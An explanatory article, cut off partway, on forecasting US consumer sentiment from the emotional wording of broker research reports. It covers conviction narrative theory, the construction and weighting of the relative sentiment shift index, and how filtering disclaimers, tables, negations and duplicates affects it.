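# Forecasting the economy from the wording of analysts' reports: building, filtering and testing text indices

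## Why might the wording of analysts' reports foretell the economy?

Text-based economic forecasting uses written documents, alongside or instead of statistics, to predict how an economy will develop. One branch uses research that banks and brokerages write for their clients. Researchers collect a few years of these documents, count the words that express some emotion or tone, turn the counts into a monthly series, and check whether the series moves before consumer confidence, output or share prices do. In an early example, *Big Data, Socio-Psychological Theory, Algorithmic Text Analysis* (Nyman and Ormerod, 2014) used 37 months of reports from 14 brokers to predict US consumer confidence.

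### What a broker report is

A broker report is a research document on markets or the economy that a bank or brokerage writes for its clients. The people who write these reports are called sell-side analysts because their employers sell services to investors. According to Moneywise, typical clients are mutual fund managers, hedge funds and pension funds. Many reports cover a single company and end with advice to buy, sell or hold its shares. Others cover whole economies. Bank of America's economists, for instance, follow more than 50 countries, study monetary policy and assess what is driving growth. Nyman and Ormerod's archive consisted mainly of economic reports, about 111 a month, some of them 50 pages long.

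Analysts write at length about what will happen, for readers who may invest based on what they read, whereas news articles are usually short and tell a general audience what has happened. A broker report also contains more than a point forecast, which is a single number such as "growth of 2% next year". Two economists can both forecast 2% while one spends ten pages on the risk of a banking crisis and the other spends ten pages on an investment boom, and a record of only their point forecasts would miss that difference.

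### Indicators, delays and the consensus

A macroeconomic indicator is a statistic about an economy as a whole, such as gross domestic product (GDP), unemployment or inflation. Most indicators are published after the period they describe. The US government publishes its first estimate of a quarter's GDP about a month after the quarter ends, and then revises it. Central banks and companies have to make decisions in the meantime. Analysts publish reports continually, so a signal in their wording would be available weeks before the official figure. Even a signal about the current month would be useful, because that month's statistics haven't been published yet.

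Forecasters already have a readily available source of early information. Before each important release, news agencies poll economists and publish the average or median answer, called the consensus forecast. A new method is useful only if it can beat this forecast. The consensus varies somewhat between agencies. On December 4, 2026, the University of Michigan's consumer sentiment index came out at 55.7, up from 51.5 in November. Reuters' *US consumer sentiment improves further in early December* (2026) reports a poll forecast of 53.0, while Econbrowser's *Preliminary UMich Sentiment Upside Surprise* (2026) gives Bloomberg's consensus as 53.4. Both groups of economists expected a rise, but less than half as large as the actual one.

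### The Michigan index

George Katona, an economist, founded the Michigan surveys in 1946 to find out how able and willing households were to spend. According to the University of Michigan's *Survey Description*, about 1,000 people now answer some 50 core questions each month. Five of them make up the main index. They ask whether the household is better or worse off than a year ago, whether it expects to be better off in a year, whether business conditions in the country will be good over the next twelve months, whether they will be good over the next five years, and whether now is a good time to buy major household items.

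The University of Michigan's *Index Calculations* gives the formula. Each question's score is the percentage of favourable replies minus the percentage of unfavourable ones, plus 100. The index is the sum of the five scores divided by 6.7558 (a figure from the base year, 1966), plus 2. If favourable and unfavourable replies balance on every question, the index is 500 / 6.7558 + 2, or about 76. The December 2026 reading of 55.7 therefore means that unfavourable replies outnumbered favourable ones by an average of about 27 percentage points per question.

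The university publishes each month's index twice. The preliminary reading, around mid-month, uses about 420 interviews and the final reading about 1,000, according to the University of Michigan's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The two seldom differ much. Nyman and Ormerod put their correlation at 0.966, so the preliminary figure already gives most of the new information.

Until 2024 the interviewers worked by telephone, which had become very slow. KUNC's *How the consumer sentiment index is made* (2023) followed one interviewer who dialled for hours before anyone agreed to talk. *Methodological Improvements Begin with April 2024 Preliminary Release* (Hsu, 2024) reported that a single completed interview required dialling more than 90 numbers and took over three hours of staff time. Joanne Hsu, who directs the surveys, moved them to the web in steps between April and July 2024, and the university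 now recruits households from a list of postal addresses.

People give gloomier answers on the web than to an interviewer. Axios' *Why one measure of consumer sentiment looks lower than the others* (2024) reports an analysis by the economists Ryan Cummings and Ernie Tedeschi, who found that the switch from phone to web had lowered the index. The University of Michigan ran both methods side by side for seven years, and its own figures also show a gap. Hsu's *Sentiment, Web-Based Data Collection, and Partisanship* (2026) gives 50.0 by phone and 46.3 on the web for June 2022, but the two series rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.97. The university's *U-M consumer sentiment surveys remain robust measurement of economic behavior* (2024) explains that it decided against an adjustment because the effect differs from question to question. The gap matters little to a forecaster who models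 monthly changes, except during the four months of the changeover, but a forecaster who models the level of the index across 2024 has to account for it.

Markets watch the University of Michigan Consumer Sentiment Index because households can put off buying a car or a refrigerator, and when many do so at once the economy slows. The US Commerce Department included the survey's measure of expectations in its index of leading indicators, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, uses Michigan data in the same way. Traders have sought the figures early. Wikipedia's article on the index cites a 2013 story that Thomson Reuters was giving elite traders early access, and an October 2014 story on the university's deal to end early release.

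### How wording could run ahead of the data

Analysts may know things that their numerical forecasts don't reflect. S&P Global (2024), which sells access to this kind of research, lists company managers and networks of industry experts among its inputs. An economist who hears from a few firms that orders have slowed may not cut a growth forecast on that evidence alone, but may well write the next report in a more cautious tone. If this happens often, the wording should improve on the same analysts' numerical forecasts, and researchers can test whether it does.

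Alternatively, analysts may have no special knowledge and simply share the mood of their clients and contacts. Those people decide how much to invest and hire, and the statistics record their decisions only later. This could plausibly explain a link with investment or share prices, but the link with households is looser. According to the University of Michigan's account of the crash of October 1987, "the fear and panic on Wall Street did not spread to Main Street".

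Reports may also help to cause what they predict. A fund manager who reads several gloomy reports may decide not to buy a company's bonds, and the company may then put off building a factory. If reports do have this effect, an index should give more weight to those that are widely read. Nyman and Ormerod weighted every document equally, though they acknowledged that some are probably more influential than others.

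### Conviction narrative theory

The studies of broker reports count words of emotion in particular because of conviction narrative theory, which David Tuckett of University College London developed with several colleagues. According to *An Algorithmic Investigation of Conviction Narrative Theory* (Nyman, 2015), the theory grew out of Tuckett's interviews with senior fund managers. He wanted to understand how they could invest billions without knowing how the investments would turn out.

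Standard decision theory deals with choices where the odds are known. Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett (2023), in *Conviction Narrative Theory*, illustrate it with a burglar who puts his chance of getting caught at 0.2. He values capture at −8 and escape at +3, so the break-in is worth 0.2 × (−8) + 0.8 × 3 = 0.8 to him, and he goes ahead. They argue that many real decisions are made under what they call radical uncertainty, where nobody can supply such numbers. The head of a toaster company who is thinking of making blenders cannot list everything that might happen, let alone give each outcome a probability.

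According to the theory, people facing radical uncertainty settle on a story that makes sense of the present and use it to imagine what would follow if they acted. Imagining a gain excites them and encourages them to act, while imagining a loss makes them anxious and holds them back. They act when the excitement outweighs the anxiety, and stay committed for as long as it does.

*The role of conviction and narrative in decision-making under radical uncertainty* (Tuckett and Nikolic, 2017) describes a fund manager, called Tristan Cooper in the paper, who was considering a construction company worth about €2 billion. Its shares had fallen after a subsidiary disclosed accounting irregularities. Cooper reasoned that a single write-off of €60 million should not matter much. He visited the finance chief, liked the explanation and bought. Six months later the company disclosed a second problem, of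 about €50 million. By his own arithmetic little had changed, but the stock was down 14% and he saw others selling, so he sold too. The shares later recovered. A record of Cooper's doubts might have predicted that sale, though his valuations would not have.

Stories like his were common in Tuckett's interviews. About 90% of the managers told at least one story about an exceptional opportunity, and 88% told at least one that raised a worry and then answered it. Johnson and colleagues concede that interviews cannot establish how people think, and a manager explaining past trades has good reason to make them sound coherent. The group's experiments are better evidence. In one, participants forecast the share prices of invented companies over two weeks. They expected prices to rise 4.3% when they had no news, rise 10.1% after good news and fall 5.9% after bad news. The news had come out before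 the latest price, so on the standard view that price already reflected it.

The step from individuals to a forecast for a whole economy is the least secure part of the argument. Nyman, Ormerod and colleagues, in *Big Data and Economic Forecasting*, treat all the stories in circulation together as an expression of the economy's confidence, and track it using the balance of excitement and anxiety words in a body of text. In *Measuring Financial Sentiment to Predict Financial Instability* (2015), the link to economic activity is that anxious people abandon or defer commitments, so activity should fall when anxiety spreads. But the experiments concern individuals making choices, while an analyst can write the word "fear" about somebody else's fear without feeling any.

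Too little anxiety can also be a bad sign. Tuckett and Nikolic describe a "divided state", in which people shut out whatever conflicts with a story they like, as many investors did with American housing before 2008. Nyman's thesis uses scope to distinguish good signs from bad. A rise in excitement across economic text as a whole should mean growth ahead, while a large gap between excitement and anxiety on one topic should mean that risk is building. The distinction is reasonable, but a forecaster has to choose the reading beforehand, because the theory could otherwise explain a boom and a crash equally well.

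### Reasons for doubt

The simplest objection is that broker reports repeat what everybody already knows. Sell-side analysts work from publicly available information, as Seven Pillars Institute's *Sell side research analyst* notes. Suppose bad employment figures come out on a Friday. Analysts write gloomier reports on Monday, and households that saw the same news give gloomier answers to the Michigan survey two weeks later. An index of the reports would predict the survey without containing anything new. Researchers therefore have to show that adding the wording improves a forecast that already uses the published data.

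Analysts also have commercial reasons for the tone they take. Fisher Investments, a money manager with its own interest in the matter, describes sell-side research as marketing that encourages clients to trade and helps win banking business from companies. The Diff's *What Does an "Analyst" Do?* adds that clients tend to place less value on the more visible parts of an analyst's work. Published reports are the most visible part, so the best information may be shared by telephone instead. Constant optimism would do little harm to an index, since it cancels out when researchers look at monthly changes. It would matter more if banks became especially optimistic in booms, when they have the most shares to sell.

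### Fitting the past and forecasting

A formula with enough adjustable weights can always reproduce past data. Nyman and Ormerod's two word lists hold about 150 words each, and their archive covers 37 months. A regression, the usual statistical method for choosing weights, could match all 37 months perfectly if it gave each of the roughly 300 words its own weight, and it could do the same with 300 words picked at random. Conviction narrative theory is appealing partly because it reduces the 300 words to a single number and predicts, before any fitting, whether a rise in that number should signal a stronger or weaker economy.

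Researchers who try many candidates one at a time will also find some that appear to work by chance. A correlation usually counts as significant if luck would produce it less than one time in 20, so a researcher who tries 200 irrelevant words can expect about ten to pass. Nyman and colleagues cite a published trading rule based on Google searches for "debt" that would have returned 326% between January 2004 and February 2011. The same rule would have earned almost as much with "colour" or "restaurant".

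In an out-of-sample test, each forecast uses only data from before the value it predicts. To forecast the Michigan index for May 2012, Nyman and Ormerod estimated their formula on data up to April and applied it to April's reports. They then added a month of data, estimated the formula again and forecast June, and repeated this each month until July 2013. Forecasters call this growing sample an expanding window.

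A researcher can still cheat under this procedure, even by accident, by running it fifty times with different word lists and publishing the best run. Every forecast in that run is made according to the rule, but the researcher chose the word list after seeing the outcomes. Nyman and Ormerod write that they analysed the text only once and did not try subsets of words or different weights. Readers have to trust them on this because they published in 2014, when all the outcomes were known. Readers would not need to if they had published each forecast before the university released its figure.

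## How does a pile of reports become a monthly number?

The Bank of England keeps research by banks and brokers, and a group at University College London got access to some of it by working with the Bank. The archive of reports from 14 brokers holds roughly 4,100 documents from June 2010 to June 2013, which the group turned into 37 numbers, one for each month. The computing takes only a few lines of code, but it is harder to decide which words to count and what to divide the counts by.

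### The archive

Ideally, Nyman would have used many years of dated texts in which people freely explain what they are doing and why. He expected broker reports to come closer to this than news does, because analysts are probably freer than journalists to give opinions. But the archive of broker reports covers only three years, while the Reuters news he used elsewhere in his thesis covers nearly nineteen.

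In *News and narratives in financial systems*, Nyman, Gregory and colleagues (2017) looked through a sample of the reports and found that they dealt mainly with the major economies, but nobody picked out the ones about the United States. Nyman and colleagues say in their 2014 workshop paper that they used the entire archive unfiltered, so a report on Japanese interest rates would count towards a forecast of American consumer confidence.

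### From pages to words

A program first converts each report to lower case. It deletes apostrophes, replaces every other non-letter character with a space, and splits the text at the spaces. It turns the invented sentence "Investors' fears eased in Q3, but the outlook isn't perfect." into ten items: investors, fears, eased, in, q, but, the, outlook, isnt, perfect. Programmers call this a bag of words, because the program ignores word order from here on. The program then looks up each item in the two word lists and finds one anxiety word, "fears", and one excitement word, "perfect".

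The program has misclassified both. Easing fears are good news, and saying that an outlook isn't perfect doesn't express excitement. Converting the text to lower case causes other mistakes. The word "great" is on the excitement list, so every mention of the Great Recession or Great Britain counts as excitement.

Mistakes like these matter little if they are steady. If analysts mention Great Britain about equally often every month, the error drops out when a forecaster looks at changes in the index. Negation seems to cause this kind of steady error, at least in Reuters news, where leaving out negated words barely changed Nyman's index. An error does damage when it varies from month to month, for example if analysts compare current events with the Great Recession mainly when markets are falling. The index would then record extra excitement in those months.

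### The two lists

The anxiety list includes "jitters", "threatening", "distrusted", "panic", "uneasy", "eroding" and "doubt". The excitement list includes "incredible", "ideal", "encouraging", "superbly", "delighted", "attract" and "win". Both lists have separate entries for different forms of the same word, such as "distrust", "distrusted" and "distrusting", and for British and American spellings, so the roughly 150 entries on each list cover far fewer ideas.

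The group began with the positive and negative words in the Harvard IV dictionary, a general-purpose resource, and with lists that Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald had compiled for financial documents. Kabiri, James and colleagues (2021) report in *The Role of Sentiment in the Economy* that the Harvard dictionary has 1,915 positive and 2,291 negative words, while Loughran and McDonald's lists have 354 positive and 2,355 negative ones. Kabiri and colleagues worry that the imbalance in Loughran and McDonald's lists may exaggerate bad news.

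Many entries in the longer lists have little to do with emotion. In Nyman's Reuters articles, "service", "get" and "run" are among the most frequent negative words from the Harvard dictionary, and "make" ranks near the top of both its positive and negative lists. A team that included a psychoanalyst, a clinical psychologist and a social anthropologist reviewed the candidate words, kept those they thought suggested attraction or repulsion, and added some of their own.

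They also left out words with an economic meaning, such as "crisis", "recession" and "bankruptcy". When a recession begins, even calm economists have to write the word "recession". An index that counted it would fall because the economy had already turned down, and a researcher might mistake that fall for a change in the economists' mood. Economists call this problem endogeneity, meaning that the predictor is itself a product of what it is supposed to predict.

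Emotional words are hard to separate from neutral ones in practice. "Uncertainty" and "boost" stayed on the lists, although an analyst can use either without expressing any feeling, as in "lower taxes will boost spending". "Negative" and "positive" also stayed, although economists routinely use them to describe growth rates. "Stress" counts as anxiety even in "stress test", an exercise in which regulators estimate how much a bank would lose in a severe downturn.

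### Do readers agree about the words?

The lists depend on the judgement of a few people, so the group needed evidence that others would sort the words the same way. In 2013 Viktor Strauss, a master's student at University College London, asked volunteers to rate the words for excitement and anxiety. Nyman and Ormerod cite his thesis as laboratory validation but don't report his results.

Turton, Kabiri and colleagues (2021) later made a fuller check in *Differentiating Approach and Avoidance from Traditional Notions of Sentiment in Economic Contexts*, using a public set of ratings for about 20,000 English words. People had rated each word for valence (how pleasant it is) and arousal (how stirring it is), and the ratings run from 0 to 1. The anxiety words averaged 0.18 for valence, compared with 0.25 for Harvard's negative words and 0.23 for Loughran and McDonald's. They averaged 0.73 for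 arousal, against about 0.60 for both other lists. So the anxiety words are more unpleasant and more stirring than ordinary negative words, as the anxiety list's compilers wanted.

The excitement list did less well. Its words scored higher on arousal than those on the other positive lists (0.65, against 0.58 for Loughran and McDonald and 0.49 for Harvard), but they were no more pleasant than Loughran and McDonald's. Turton and colleagues then compared the lists on 65 finer features of meaning, which they estimated with a model trained on 535 words that people had rated. The anxiety list stood out on fear, surprise, drive and cognition as well as arousal, even when they compared it with equally unpleasant words. The excitement list differed only in arousal. Turton and colleagues, who include Tuckett, concede that it may measure something close to ordinary positive sentiment.

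These ratings show that readers broadly share the team's sense of the words, but they can't show how economists use them, because the raters saw each word by itself. Someone who reads "stress" alone will think of tension, and probably not of a bank's capital.

Using Reuters' London news, Nyman and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between an index built from their own special word lists and one built from Loughran and McDonald's. The choice of lists would therefore make little difference to most large swings, though the two indices could easily differ in a single month.

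### The formula

For any collection of texts, the relative sentiment shift is

RSS = (number of excitement words − number of anxiety words) / size of the text

The broker index applies this formula to all of a month's reports together. It rises when analysts use more excitement words, fewer anxiety words, or both. Every word on the lists has the same weight, so "panic" lowers the score as much as "question". Nyman considered giving stronger words more weight but thought that weights suited to one archive might fail on another. Frequency still acts as a weight, because a word that appears a thousand times moves the index far more than one that appears twice. In Reuters news, the 50 most frequent words on each list carry most of the information.

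Subtracting the anxiety count from the excitement count also hides how emotional the reports are overall. A month with 3,000 excitement words and 2,000 anxiety words gets the same score as an equally long month with 2,000 and 1,000. Nyman and colleagues therefore plotted the two emotions separately in their 2017 draft, and found that anxiety accounted for much of the movement in the broker index. This is reassuring because, judging by the ratings, the anxiety list is the better defined of the two.

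Emotion words are rare. Kabiri and colleagues applied the same method to the *Wall Street Journal* of 1920 to 1933 and found about 22,000 of them in an average month of 2.5 million words, or less than 1%. A small archive contains fewer of them, so chance affects its score more. Nyman and colleagues say the broker index is more volatile than their Reuters index because it uses fewer documents.

### What to divide by

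Without a divisor, the index would grow whenever brokers wrote more. "Size of the text" could mean the number of documents, words or characters, and Nyman tried all three on US Reuters news from January 1996 to October 2014. He also tried the number of times "the" appears, as a rough measure of how much ordinary prose there is. The table gives the correlation of each version with the one that divides by the number of words.

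| Divisor | Excitement | Anxiety | Excitement minus anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 0.996 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Occurrences of "the" | 0.825 | 0.970 | 0.954 |
| Documents | 0.306 | 0.882 | 0.969 |

Dividing by words or by characters gives practically the same result here, because the average length of a word hardly changes. But Reuters articles grew longer over these years, so the average article contained more words of every kind, including excitement words. Dividing by documents makes this look like growing excitement, and the resulting series has a correlation of only 0.306 with the one divided by words.

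Yet the difference between the two emotions comes out almost the same, at 0.969. Suppose an average article contains 3.0 excitement words and 2.9 anxiety words, and articles then double in length without any change of tone. Each count rises by about three words, to 6.0 and 5.8, but the difference rises only from 0.1 to 0.2. Subtraction removes most of the trend as long as the two counts are nearly equal. Much more of it would remain if excitement words far outnumbered anxiety words.

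Nyman chose to divide by the number of words, not the number of documents, for the Reuters series. One of his reasons was that any correlation between excitement and anxiety should be negative. The correlation was −0.145 when he divided by words and +0.671 when he divided by documents. He admits that he could make this argument only after seeing the whole series, and that he might well have chosen to divide by documents beforehand.

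For the broker index, the group divided by the number of characters. Nyman and Ormerod say in a footnote that characters are more appropriate because some reports contain tables and others do not. This explanation is too short to be convincing. A table of growth rates is mostly digits, which the cleaning step removes, so it adds few words to a report. But if the program counts characters before cleaning, the table may add thousands of them, and a report with many tables gets a score closer to zero than its prose alone would give. Dividing by the number of times "the" appears would have avoided this, and Nyman himself mentions tables as a reason to consider it. The choice may have made little difference. Nyman found near-perfect agreement between words and characters, but he compared divisors only on Reuters news, so the agreement may not hold for broker reports.

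### How much does each report count?

Dividing by the total amount of text also determines how much influence each report has. For example, a month might have only two reports. Report A has 100,000 characters, with 40 excitement words and 20 anxiety words. Report B has 20,000 characters, with 4 excitement words and 12 anxiety words.

The broker index pools the two reports, which together have 44 excitement words and 32 anxiety words in 120,000 characters. The score is therefore 12 / 120,000, or +1 per 10,000 characters. A researcher could instead score each report separately and take the average. Report A scores 20 / 100,000, or +2 per 10,000, and report B scores −8 / 20,000, or −4 per 10,000. The average is −1 per 10,000, so scoring the reports separately turns the month's score from positive to negative.

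Pooling weights each report by its share of the characters. Report A has five sixths of the text and report B one sixth, so the pooled score is 5/6 × 2 + 1/6 × (−4) = +1. Nyman and Ormerod's formula therefore gives a 50-page report about 25 times the weight of a two-page note. They say that all documents have equal weight, which is true in the sense that they did not mark any report as more important than another. Dividing the pooled counts by the number of documents would not make the weights equal, because a long report would still contribute more words. Equal weights require a separate score for each report. Turton and colleagues did this with Reuters news, scoring each article relative to its own length before combining the scores by month.

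Pooling reduces the influence of short texts, whose scores are erratic: a note of 2,000 characters that happens to contain two anxiety words and no excitement words scores −10 per 10,000, and in a simple average it would count as much as a long and careful study. A 50-page report has also usually taken more work. But length is a poor guide to how many people read a report or how much its author knows, and pooling lets the index change for reasons unrelated to mood. Suppose that in the following month report A is half as long, with 50,000 characters, 20 excitement words and 10 anxiety words, while report B stays the same. Although neither analyst has changed tone, the pooled score falls from +1 to about +0.3 because the gloomy report now makes up a larger share of the text, while the average of the separate scores stays at −1.

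The same thing can happen between brokers. The 14 brokers publish 111 documents a month, or about eight each, and the formula doesn't account for who wrote them. If a habitually pessimistic bank publishes twelve reports in May and four in June, the index will tend to rise in June even if no one has become more optimistic. A researcher could address this by calculating a score for each broker and then averaging the 14 scores. Scoring each report separately would not solve it. The broker scores would also show whether a swing in the index came from most of the brokers or from one or two.

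### From the level to the monthly change

Nyman and colleagues estimated how far their indices depend on particular words. They gave every word a random weight, keeping the total equal to the length of the list, and recalculated the index. After many repetitions, they took the range that contained 95% of the results. A wide range would mean that the score depended on a few words. The range does not include the uncertainty from which reports happened to be in the archive. Nyman and colleagues mention that drawing random samples of the reports themselves could measure this. This sampling uncertainty matters more for 111 broker reports a month than for the Reuters London series, which has about 6,100 articles.

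To forecast the Michigan index, Nyman and Ormerod used the monthly change in the broker index. If the index falls from +1.0 in June to +0.4 in July, the change is −0.6, which counts as bad news even though excitement words still outnumber anxiety words. Using the change cancels any constant optimism. It also matches their target, the change from one month's final Michigan reading to the next month's preliminary reading.

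Using changes in the index instead of its level adds noise, because each change combines the random errors of two months. If those errors are independent and equally large, the typical error in the change is √2, or about 1.4, times the error in a single month's index. The real changes may also be smaller than the differences in level between a good year and a bad one, so noise can make up a larger share of the measured changes.

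The 37 monthly values give 36 changes. Nyman and Ormerod paired the first, from June to July 2010, with the Michigan change from the final July reading to the preliminary August reading. They paired the last, from May to June 2013, with the preliminary reading for July 2013. If the brokers' reports reached the archive without much delay, a forecaster could have calculated the index at the end of a month and predicted the university's next figure about two weeks before the university published it.

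## What should be filtered out, and does it change the index?

A filter is any rule that decides which documents, passages or words enter an index, or how much weight they get. Nyman and Ormerod counted the emotion words in every report they had, whatever its subject. The London group tried several filters on Reuters news. Leaving out negated words barely changed the index, which had a correlation of 0.999 with the original. Keeping only the sentences about property lowered the correlation to 0.57. Broker reports are harder to filter because they contain material that news articles lack, such as pages of legal text.

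### Which documents?

Nyman defines the selection of documents formally. Let D be a database whose entries have labelled fields, such as date, language, tags and text. For a pattern of characters r, the selected texts are

T[r ⊆ text] = { t[text] : t is in D, and r occurs in t[text] }

The program checks each entry t for the pattern and keeps the text if it finds the pattern. Conditions on the other fields work the same way. To select American news from more than 20 million Reuters articles, Nyman kept only English-language articles that were published by Reuters, contained "NEW YORK" or "WASHINGTON" in the text, and had no tag for sport, weather or human interest. This left 2,219,647 articles from January 1996 to October 2014, or about 9,800 a month.

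The place names are in capitals because they come from the line at the top of a story that says where the reporter filed it. *Measuring Financial Sentiment to Predict Financial Instability* uses a slightly stricter rule, that the text must begin with one of the two names. Both rules select articles by where journalists wrote them, so a story about Greek debt filed from New York counts as American. Nyman justifies this by arguing that journalists' language reflects the mood of the people around them, but that claim is hard to check.

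The city may not matter much. The broker index correlates at 0.68 with the index of Reuters' American news and, according to the 2017 draft by Nyman and colleagues, at 0.71 with the index of its London news. Brokers' reports resemble American news no more closely than London news, perhaps because all three follow the same international events.

Nyman and colleagues could have applied such a filter to the broker reports in 2014, but it would have been awkward. Nearly every report on the world economy mentions the United States, so a search for the name would remove few of them. A stricter rule, such as requiring the name in the title, might leave a third of the 111 reports each month, which would make the random error in each month's score about √3, or 1.7, times as large. Using the whole archive also meant the group made one fewer choice that could have produced a good result by luck.

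### Which passages?

A long report may cover interest rates, oil and house prices, and a researcher may want only one of them. *Measuring Financial Sentiment* lists three ways to focus on a topic, with "liquidity" as the example. The program can count all the emotion words in any article that contains the topic word, only those in the same sentence as the topic word, or only those within a set number of characters of it.

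The choice affects which emotion words the program finds. An invented example is "Property prices rose again in March. Some lenders fear a fall." If the topic is property, the same-sentence rule misses "fear" because it is in the second sentence. A limit of 100 characters would catch it. Searching the whole article would also catch it, along with every emotion word unrelated to property.

Nyman and colleagues tried the same-sentence rule in their 2017 draft. They kept only the sentences in Reuters' London news that mentioned "property" and calculated the relative sentiment shift from those. The series rose for at least four years and peaked towards the end of 2006, well before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. Its correlation with the index of all London news was 0.57. The two series therefore share only about a third of their variation (the square of the correlation),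 so this filter changes the index substantially.

Nyman and colleagues suggest such a series could help detect overexcitement in one part of the economy. But they chose property years after the crash, knowing it had been at the centre. A central banker in 2005 would have had to watch dozens of topics, and some would have risen for just as long without a crash following. The early peak would be stronger evidence if they had also reported how often other topics gave false alarms.

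### Disclaimers and tables

Broker reports usually end with legal text about the bank's interests and the limits of its liability. An invented but typical sentence is "Please contact your adviser with any questions concerning this report." Both "questions" and "concerning" are on the anxiety list, so the program would count two anxiety words even though the sentence expresses no anxiety.

A simple example shows when this matters. Suppose every report has 20,000 characters of analysis, with 10 excitement words and 6 anxiety words, followed by 5,000 characters of legal text with 2 anxiety words. The analysis alone scores 4 / 20,000, or +2 per 10,000 characters. The whole report scores 2 / 25,000, or +0.8. In general,

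score of the whole = (1 − b) × p + b × q

where p is the score of the analysis, q is the score of the legal text and b is the legal text's share of all characters. Here p is +2, q is −4 and b is 0.2.

The legal text does not harm a forecast as long as b and q stay the same. It lowers every month's score by a fixed amount, which disappears when the researcher looks at changes, and it shrinks every change by a fifth, which the regression offsets with a larger coefficient. A change in b, however, causes an error. Suppose that in August the analysts write short notes instead of long studies, so each report has 10,000 characters of analysis with 5 excitement words and 3 anxiety words. The legal text is as long as before and now makes up a third of the total. The score falls from +0.8 to 0, although the analysis has the same tone. A change in q also causes an error. If a bank's lawyers rewrite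 its disclaimer, the index jumps that month, and one false jump matters in a sample of 36 changes.

Recent studies of analysts' reports on companies remove this legal text. Lv (2024), in *The Value of Information from Sell-side Analysts*, split 223,091 reports on large American companies into sentences. Lv took one report from each of the 20 largest brokers, labelled its sentences by hand as legal text or analysis, and used them to train BERT, a small language model, to tell the two apart. The model classified 97.31% of the sentences in a separate test correctly. It may do worse on reports from small brokers, whose lawyers use other phrases, but even an imperfect filter would remove most of the legal text.

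Another method is to sort every sentence by topic and drop the unwanted topics. In *Do Sell-side Analyst Reports Have Investment Value?* (2025), Lv describes a classifier with 16 topics, including "Appendices and Disclosures", trained on 17,028 hand-labelled sentences from 100 reports. It put 8.32% of about seven million sentences under "Risk Factors". A filter for legal text leaves these sentences in because they are the analysts' own words, but they can also be routine. An analyst may copy a paragraph on risks from one report to the next without feeling any more worried. Lv found that the mix of topics was fairly stable from year to year, so this text may add about the same amount of anxiety to the index each year.

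Tables are easier to recognise. *The Structure of Financial Equity Research Reports* (2024) examined 4,964 statements in 72 reports from 23 research providers. Of these, 764 were of a kind that always appeared in tables, 980 were of a kind that appeared only in text, and about half could take either form. Deleting tables therefore loses information, though little of it is emotional. Tables can also add false emotion. If a table of credit ratings has the word "negative" beside twelve countries, the program counts twelve anxiety words. Dividing the count by the number of characters does not correct this error.

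Kim and Lim (2026), in *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions*, are stricter. They kept only the title, summary and main paragraphs of 41,640 reports and removed tables, figures, disclaimers and short fragments. They also hid company names and any statement about the target price, which is the share price an analyst expects, to test whether the rest of the text reflected changes in that price. Hiding these made almost no difference to how well their scores separated reports that raised the target from reports that cut it. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the result was 0.860 with the full text and 0.859 with names and targets hidden. Kim and Lim do not report a similar comparison for disclaimers or tables, so the effect of removing those is unknown.

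### Copies, and brokers who come and go

A bank may send out a note twice because the first version had a mistake, or reprint the week's notes in a Friday digest. Suppose a month has 110 reports that score +1 each and one gloomy report that scores −10, all of the same length. The index is (110 − 10) / 111, or +0.90. If the gloomy report is in the archive three times, the index is (110 − 30) / 113, or +0.71. A researcher can compare reports in pairs and drop near-identical copies. Some copies may be worth keeping, since a bank is more likely to reprint what it considers important, but the researcher should decide this deliberately instead of counting every copy in full by default.

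A similar error occurs when a broker joins or leaves the archive. Suppose 13 brokers always score +1, a fourteenth always scores −5, and all of them write the same amount. The index is (13 − 5) / 14, or about +0.57. If the fourteenth broker stops sending reports, the index rises to +1, even though the other brokers' scores haven't changed. Statisticians who measure inflation have the same problem when a product disappears from the shops, and they often compare only the products on sale in both months. A researcher could likewise calculate each monthly change using only the brokers who wrote in both months, which in this example gives a change of zero.

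The problem grows with the length of the archive. Gultekin, Shohfi and colleagues studied more than 700,000 reports from 1983 to 2017 and found that their length and vocabulary had changed significantly (*How Have Stock Markets Responded to 35 Years of Analyst Reports?*, 2019). Such drift is probably small over the three years of the broker archive. Kim and Lim avoid changes in the mix of brokers by using reports from a single global brokerage from 2017 to 2026, but the companies it covers still change, and the median company was in their sample for only 3.5 years.

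### Negated words

Nyman's negation rule ignores an emotion word if "no", "not", "none", "neither", "never" or "nobody" appears in the three words before it. In "we are not very worried", the program skips "worried" rather than counting it as excitement, which is sensible because a person who isn't worried may not be excited either.

In American Reuters news, the filtered series had a correlation of 0.999 with the original, both in levels and in monthly changes. In their 2017 draft, Nyman and colleagues give 0.99 for the London news in one place and 0.999 in another. At either figure, the filter hardly matters. Suppose writers always negate 5% of excitement words and 3% of anxiety words. In one month the program finds 3,000 excitement words and 2,000 anxiety words, a difference of 1,000. In the next it finds 2,800 and 2,200, a difference of 600. Filtering out the negated words reduces the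 differences to 910 and 526. The index then falls by 384 instead of 400, and a regression would adjust for the smaller change.

The rule uses only six words, so it misses many negations, including contractions such as "isn't" and phrases such as "hardly encouraging". A better rule could change the index more, but only if people negated emotion words more often in some months than in others.

Broker reports might be such a case. Analysts may write "we are not worried about the banks" to calm nervous clients, which they have no reason to do in quiet times. The program would then count extra anxiety when clients were anxious. This error could improve a forecast of consumer confidence if households were nervous about the same things. The Reuters test can't show whether this happens, because news reporters don't write to reassure clients.

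### Do the words on a list move together?

Nyman and colleagues also tested the word lists by removing "uncertain", "uncertainty", "boost", "boosted", "boosts", "exuberance" and "exuberant" from their London index, because these words can have an economic meaning. The new series had a correlation of 0.99 with the old one. They conclude that economic terms probably do not affect the measure. That goes a little too far, because they kept "positive" and "negative", which also describe growth rates. In Nyman's American articles, "positive" is the most frequent word on the excitement list and "negative" the second most frequent on the anxiety list.

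Replacing the lists with Loughran and McDonald's changes the index more. The two London indices have a correlation of 0.84, so they share about 70% of their variation. To judge which lists are better, Nyman tested whether the words on each list rise and fall in frequency together, as "fear", "worry" and "doubt" should if they all express one emotion. He used the 50 most frequent words from each list and 226 months of American Reuters news.

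He first rescaled the 50 monthly series so that each had a variance of 1. (Variance measures how far a series swings around its average.) He then found the principal component, which is the weighted sum of the 50 series that varies the most when the squares of the weights must add up to 1. Its variance is the largest eigenvalue of the table of correlations between the words. This eigenvalue would be 50 if all the words were perfectly correlated, and 1 if they were unrelated and the series were infinitely long.

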